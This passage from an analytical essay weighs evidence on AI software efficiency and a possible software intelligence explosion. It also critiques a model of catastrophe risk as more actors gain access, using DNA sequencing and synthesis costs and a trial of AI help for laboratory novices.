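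Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the missing gain to two changes that help more as models get larger. The first was the move from LSTMs, older networks that read text one piece at a time, to the Transformers used today. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The second was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the gain is 352-fold from the first change and 3.7-fold from the second. Together they explain 88 per cent of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

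This makes the usual division between hardware and software misleading. A modern Transformer appears to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency over an LSTM every year, even without new inventions, because developers increase training compute about fourfold each year. It gains nothing over an earlier Transformer. If the 3-fold annual software gain includes this effect, only about 1.8-fold (3/1.63) would remain after compute stopped growing. A 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would then take 11 years instead of 6.3.

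The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained very small models and extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They note that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Their experiments leave out improvements in training data and reinforcement learning, which may matter more now.

The Epoch AI author thinks data quality explains much of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold annual gain would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, although their designs are fairly similar. Developers now filter their text carefully and generate some of it with other models. Leading models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. This improvement is some evidence that software can make up for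 slower hardware, at least for a while. But generating data with large models takes compute that training figures often leave out.

### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

If AI could do the work of AI researchers, a lab could run more or smarter AI researchers each time its software improved. Each improvement might then lead to a larger one, and progress would accelerate even if the lab's chips stayed the same. This hypothetical process is called a software intelligence explosion.

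Whether the feedback between better software and faster research speeds up progress depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the feedback dies out if r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs at OpenAI. In natural logarithms, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. With a weight of two thirds on compute, inputs grew by 1.15, so r is about 0.96.

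That estimate is almost exactly at the threshold of 1, but it assumes that compute grows along with labour, whereas in a software explosion only labour grows. If labour has a weight of one third, the estimate falls to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, which use the number of published papers as the input, also fall below 1 after this correction.

Faster software progress would raise these values. If software improved 10-fold a year, r would be about 2.0 before the correction and 0.67 after it. By the corrected calculation, software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for progress to accelerate on fixed compute. Only the higher catch-up estimates reach that rate, and they partly reflect gains from copying larger models.

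### Do experiments need more chips?

Tom Davidson makes the best-known case that compute wouldn't stop an explosion early, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics say AI research is experimental, so a million brilliant researchers would still have to wait for chips. Davidson examines a version of this objection based on a standard formula from economics:

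Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. All three quantities equal 1 today. If ρ is zero, Y is the square root of K × L and can grow without limit. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers there are. The table shows Y with compute fixed.

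| AI research labour, compared with today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. An Epoch AI article used −0.4, a figure for American manufacturing. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The economic data cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The data also show what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

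Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that more efficient software doesn't increase their number. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed.

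This answer is only partly convincing. Labs' total compute for experiments grew enormously over those ten years, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looked like software progress came from scaling up. Some ideas also work in small models but fail in large ones, so labs can't always rely on small-scale tests. Davidson says that a ρ of −0.2 instead of 0 matters little in the early stages, but already makes progress three times slower at 1,000 times today's labour.

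Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. The Epoch AI newsletter predicts strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of software progress on that scale. That is within Davidson's range, so the two estimates differ less than the arguments behind them suggest.

Direct evidence on ρ is contradictory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated whether AI companies can replace compute with researchers. According to Ho and Whitfill, the two inputs look like substitutes if experiments can be any size, but like very strong complements if experiments must grow with the largest training runs, in which case extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

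Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments rather than more statistics on old data. A lab could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover. It could also test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough chips for this second test.

Training data could be another bottleneck. Forethought replies in its newsletter that software progress includes learning the same abilities from less data, so an explosion wouldn't require data to keep growing as it has. Ho and Whitfill add that AI could improve the data by checking it or generating more varied problems.

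### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up progress there. But even if AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, as Lifland and colleagues calculate, that barely helps to estimate ρ, which describes how easily research labour can replace compute. By Davidson's formula, an acceleration of that size on fixed compute would take 2.9 times as much research labour if ρ is 0 and 3.3 times as much if ρ is −0.4. Nobody can measure the labour of AI systems precisely enough to distinguish these two values. The two cases differ clearly only when labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold.

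The rising success rates of OpenAI's agents on research tasks are even harder to convert into a measure of research speed. A researcher whose agent writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes may still wait a week for chips to run it, in which case the faster coding would speed up the project only slightly.

Anthropic's result isn't a test of progress on fixed compute either, because the company's spending on compute was rising very fast at the time. METR doubts that faster compute growth caused the acceleration, but the acceleration may still have depended on compute continuing to grow.

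## What the growth path means for biotechnology and the number of people able to cause a catastrophe

Cheaper computing and better software mean that a leading lab could build dangerous AI sooner. They also let more people afford abilities that only the leaders had before. The same argument applies to biotechnology, where costs have at times fallen faster than those of chips. If enough people gain access to a dangerous technology, the total risk can become large even though each of them is very unlikely to cause a disaster.

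### Many small risks

Suppose a technology could cause a global catastrophe through accident or misuse, and only 100 groups can afford it. If each group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. If the price then falls until 100,000 groups can afford the technology, the yearly risk rises to 63 per cent, even though no group has become more careless or hostile.

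Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, turned this argument into a model. They started from work by Sotos, who kept the number of actors constant and found that a civilisation would typically last hundreds or thousands of years. Shovelain and Turchin thought this assumption was unrealistic and let the number grow exponentially as costs fall, citing Moore's law and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. They concluded that the risk would go from negligible to overwhelming within about ten years, a "dangerous decade" that could start in the 2020s.

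Shovelain and Turchin's paper is an unfinished draft. They stopped working on it in 2018 and later put it online with their comments to each other still in the text and a row of question marks in place of one equation. One entry in its main table gives a probability of 95 per cent where the formula gives 9.5. In a note on the online version, one of them ranks AI and drone warfare above the other risks but still defends the draft's main idea.

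### Redoing the sum

If n actors each have a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × T).

This formula works only if n is constant. When n grows, each year has its own chance of survival, and the probability of surviving the whole period is the product of these chances. The draft contains this correct version, but its graph and table put the final number of actors into the constant-n formula. This shortcut is wrong because most of those actors weren't there in the earlier years, so they couldn't have caused a catastrophe then. If the number doubles every two years, the shortcut overstates total exposure about sevenfold after 20 years.

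Because p is small, the correct product is very nearly

P = 1 − exp(−p × the sum of n over the years).

If p is 0.00001 and the number of actors starts at 100 and doubles every two years, there are 102,400 actors after 20 years, and the sum is about 295,000 actor-years. Multiplying this by p gives 2.95, so P is about 95 per cent. The table shows the time to reach three levels of risk on four growth paths. On the linear path, the number of actors rises by 35 a year, the same rate at which the two-year doubling path starts.

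| Number of actors | 10% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 105 years | 690 years | 3,000 years |
| Linear growth | 22 years | 60 years | 129 years |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | 11 years | 20 years | 43 years |
| Doubling every two years | 10 years | 16 years | 20 years |

With the same inputs, the shortcut would give 10 per cent after 7.6 years and 95 per cent after 15. So the mistake brings the dates forward by three to five years but doesn't create the explosive pattern. The draft's published curve also differs from its description, because the curve starts with a single actor and doubles every 1.4 years instead of every two.

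### Linear growth is slower, but not safe

Shovelain and Turchin claim that even if linear growth describes some of their inputs better, "the probability will still grow very quickly". They are partly right. With linear growth, the risk reaches 10 per cent in 22 years, which is about a fifth of the time it takes with a constant number of actors and only twice the time it takes with continued doubling. Anyone who plans for the early part of the distribution, as Turchin recommends for AI, would still have to act soon.

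The claim fails for the later part. Going from 10 to 95 per cent takes ten years with doubling but 107 years with linear growth, so the linear path has no dangerous decade. After 20 years, the yearly risk is 64 per cent with doubling and 0.8 per cent with linear growth. People on the linear path would have several generations to notice the danger and respond. A levelling-off at 10,000 actors offers limited reassurance, because early growth is nearly as fast as with doubling and the risk then stays at about 10 per cent a year.

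The growth path also determines how much the value of p matters. Nobody has measured p, and 0.00001 is only an example. If the true value is a tenth as large, continued doubling reaches 10 per cent in 17 years instead of 10, and 95 per cent in 27 years instead of 20. Linear growth reaches 10 per cent in 75 years instead of 22, and 95 per cent in more than 400 years instead of 129. The draft's claim that its results are insensitive to the starting values therefore holds for exponential growth but not for linear growth.

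Shovelain and Turchin propose a global system that would license a limited number of actors and enforce safety rules. Permanently excluding nine out of ten actors has the same effect on the sum as dividing p by ten. This would postpone the 10 per cent date by less than seven years if the number of remaining actors keeps doubling every two years, and by more than 50 years if it grows linearly. A fixed cap on the number of actors would do more in either case, but a regulator would have to enforce it while prices kept falling.

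### Actors, defences and access in the model

The most doubtful assumption is that p stays the same. Shovelain and Turchin expect it to rise as the technology becomes more capable, and they plot a version in which catastrophe becomes almost certain within one doubling. In that version, p passes 1 in less than three years, which is impossible for a probability. One of their comments mentions this problem, but they never fixed it.

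Technology can also lower p by improving defences. Cheap sequencing, for example, helps health agencies identify a new disease early. The outcome in the model depends on whether p falls faster than n rises. If n doubles every two years and p halves every four, the total risk reaches 10 and 95 per cent later, after 17 and 36 years. If p halves every two years, the total risk grows as slowly as with a constant number of actors. If p halves every 18 months, it never exceeds 1 per cent. The draft's conclusion that catastrophe is practically inevitable depends on leaving improving defences out of its equations.

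The model also treats the actors as independent, although they may all face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the technology can't cause a global catastrophe at all, and otherwise p is 0.00002. The average p is unchanged, and with doubling the risk still reaches 10 per cent after about ten and a half years. But the risk can never exceed 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that no catastrophe is possible. This kind of uncertainty therefore has little effect on the near-term risk, but it greatly weakens claims that a catastrophe is inevitable.

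One actor's attempt could inspire imitators or frighten governments into strict controls. Shovelain and Turchin similarly think that smaller catastrophes would probably come first and might stop technological progress before a larger one became possible. They consider most biological catastrophes unlikely to cause extinction. That weakens the case for expecting extinction, but a disaster bad enough to stop technological progress would still be very harmful.

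Finally, the model assumes that access depends on price. The draft suggests that if wealth follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people own much more than the rest, halving a price triples the number of people who can afford it. With prices halving every two years, this would bring the 10 and 95 per cent dates forward to about 7 and 13 years. But the rule describes the rich end of the distribution and must fail once most people can afford the technology. Some people who can afford the technology may also be unable to use it.

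### Sequencing fell fastest between 2007 and 2011

Shovelain and Turchin cite DNA sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical units, or bases, in DNA, as evidence that biotechnology outpaces Moore's law. They write that the price of sequencing a genome fell tens of millions of times in two decades. Official figures show a smaller fall. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, has tracked costs at the centres it funds. Its cost per human genome fell about 180,000-fold, from $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in 2022 (the 2022 figure is from DataHub, based on the institute's data). Even measured from the $3 billion budget of the Human Genome Project, which produced the first sequence, the fall is less than 6-million-fold.

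A quantity that doubled every two years would have risen about 1,300-fold over the same period, so sequencing still improved much faster than Moore's law. It gained most of this lead in the four years after October 2007, when the centres replaced their old machines with a new generation that reads many DNA fragments at once. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) gives the full series. The table combines it with Carlson's (2022) prices for gene synthesis, the manufacture of gene-length DNA.

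| Technology and period | Fall in cost or price | Halving time | Compared with Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing, 2001 to October 2007 | 13-fold | 1.6 years | slightly faster |
| Sequencing, October 2007 to October 2011 | 920-fold | 5 months | much faster |
| Sequencing, October 2011 to April 2015 | 1.8-fold | 4 years | slower |
| Sequencing, October 2015 to 2022 | 2.4-fold | 5 years | slower |
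| Gene synthesis, 1999 to 2007 | 50-fold | 1.4 years | faster |
| Gene synthesis, 2007 to 2014 | 3.3-fold | 4 years | slower |
| Gene synthesis, 2014 to 2017 | 7.5-fold | 1 year | faster |

The sequencing rows leave out a single step in 2015, when another new machine cut the cost from about $4,200 to $1,200 within six months. Even with that step, the cost fell only about 15-fold between October 2011 and 2022, whereas halving every two years would have cut it 39-fold. Sequencing has improved in a few large jumps separated by slow periods, so a smooth exponential describes its progress badly.

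For most of the period, the centres calculated the cost per genome by measuring what it cost to read a million bases and scaling that up to the size of a human genome. The older machines had to read each base about 6 times, while most of the newer ones need about 30 because they read shorter fragments. This is why the raw cost per base fell about 880,000-fold, nearly five times as much as the cost per genome. The figures include labour, equipment and overheads but leave out most of the work of interpreting the results.

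There are no official figures after 2022. As of November 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, which uses NHGRI's data, still ended in that year. Companies claim that prices have fallen quickly since then. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced supplies that it said would allow a $60 genome. Compared with $525 in 2022, that would mean the price had halved about every 17 months, again faster than Moore's law. But a supplier's headline price probably leaves out some costs that NHGRI counts, so the true improvement is likely to be smaller.

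Sequencing now requires little human work, which is better evidence of recent progress. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson reports that an earlier Ultima machine can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs only about an hour of a person's time to start a run. He finds that output per person has recently grown much faster than Moore's law.

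### Writing DNA has become cheaper much more slowly

Synthesis is more relevant than sequencing to the argument about access, because reading DNA doesn't enable anyone to make it. *DNA synthesis technologies to close the gene writing gap* (2023) shows a large gap between the amounts of DNA one person can read and write in a day. In Carlson's data, the gap was already 80-fold in 2007, before the new sequencing machines had spread. He has no later figures for synthesis machines, because suppliers keep the performance of their own equipment private.

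Gene synthesis prices fell from $25 per base in 1999 to 2 cents in 2017, halving every 1.7 years on average. They don't seem to have fallen since. A market report cited in *DNA storage*, a paper on archiving medical data, puts the price at about 9 cents per base pair. BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* (2026) reports that one supplier cut its price to 7 cents in January 2026, matching what rivals charged for less accurate DNA. A base pair contains two bases, one on each strand, so these prices may equal 3.5 to 4.5 cents per base, about twice Carlson's figure for 2017. The products differ in length and quality, but their prices show no sign of halving every two years.

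Even the steep fall between 2014 and 2017 is uncertain. In *On DNA and Transistors*, a post from about the middle of that period, Carlson wrote that gene prices were falling by only about 5 per cent a year, but his later table shows a fivefold fall between 2014 and 2016. Differences in what suppliers charged may explain part of the discrepancy. Carlson also says that many suppliers sold DNA at a loss, which is one reason so many went bankrupt. The short strands that suppliers assemble into genes fell in price more slowly than Moore's law throughout. The usual kind became only 15 times cheaper between 1995 and 2017, though a newer production method makes much cheaper strands, often of lower quality.

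Carlson gives a good economic reason why DNA synthesis need not improve as chips have. A better phone needs more transistors, so demand for transistors has grown faster than their price has fallen, and the revenue has paid for new factories. A company that uses engineered microbes to make a drug needs to buy the right DNA only once, because the microbes copy it as they multiply. The worldwide market for synthetic genes was worth only $137 million in 2014. With so little revenue, suppliers have much less money than chip makers to improve their technology, and Carlson sees no guarantee that prices will keep falling.

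If the number of capable actors depended on synthesis prices, the model would therefore give much later dates. With prices falling 5 per cent a year and the draft's Pareto rule, risk would reach 10 per cent after about 28 years and 95 per cent after about 67. With flat prices, as in the constant case, it would take 105 and 3,000 years. Synthesis is also only part of the cost of using DNA. Carlson noted in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (2014) that most of the expense lies in putting DNA into an organism and testing the result.

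These records also show that biotechnology doesn't simply follow computing. Sequencing costs fell sharply after 2007 because of new machines, while chips were improving at an ordinary pace, and DNA synthesis prices stalled while AI computing grew enormously. The pace of chip improvement would therefore not by itself determine how safe biotechnology is or how much DNA costs. Computing is more likely to affect access to biotechnology through AI that replaces expert knowledge.

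### AI help for novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI could do this. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading language models of the time without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks.

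Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, so they overestimated both the novices and the benefit of AI. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

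AI did seem to help with smaller steps. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore quite likely, but a very large one is not, at least for these people and models.

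The trial is weaker evidence about the full sequence, because so few people finished. Given the success rate without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies and let them do simplified tasks separately, so a complete project would be harder than the trial. But AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025, and people are getting better at using it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

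With those limits, the trial is good evidence that skill can remain a barrier after people have information and equipment. In Shovelain and Turchin's model, such a barrier reduces the number of capable actors. Suppose that only 1 in 17 people with access succeeds, as in the whole trial, and that this share stays constant. If access doubles every two years, the barrier delays every date by about eight years, because access must double about four more times to make up for it. With linear growth, the barrier moves the 10 per cent date from 22 years to 99. These delays only illustrate the arithmetic, since the tasks in the trial fall far short of causing a catastrophe. If better AI doubled the share of people who succeed, it would bring the dates forward by about two years on the exponential path and by several decades on the linear one.
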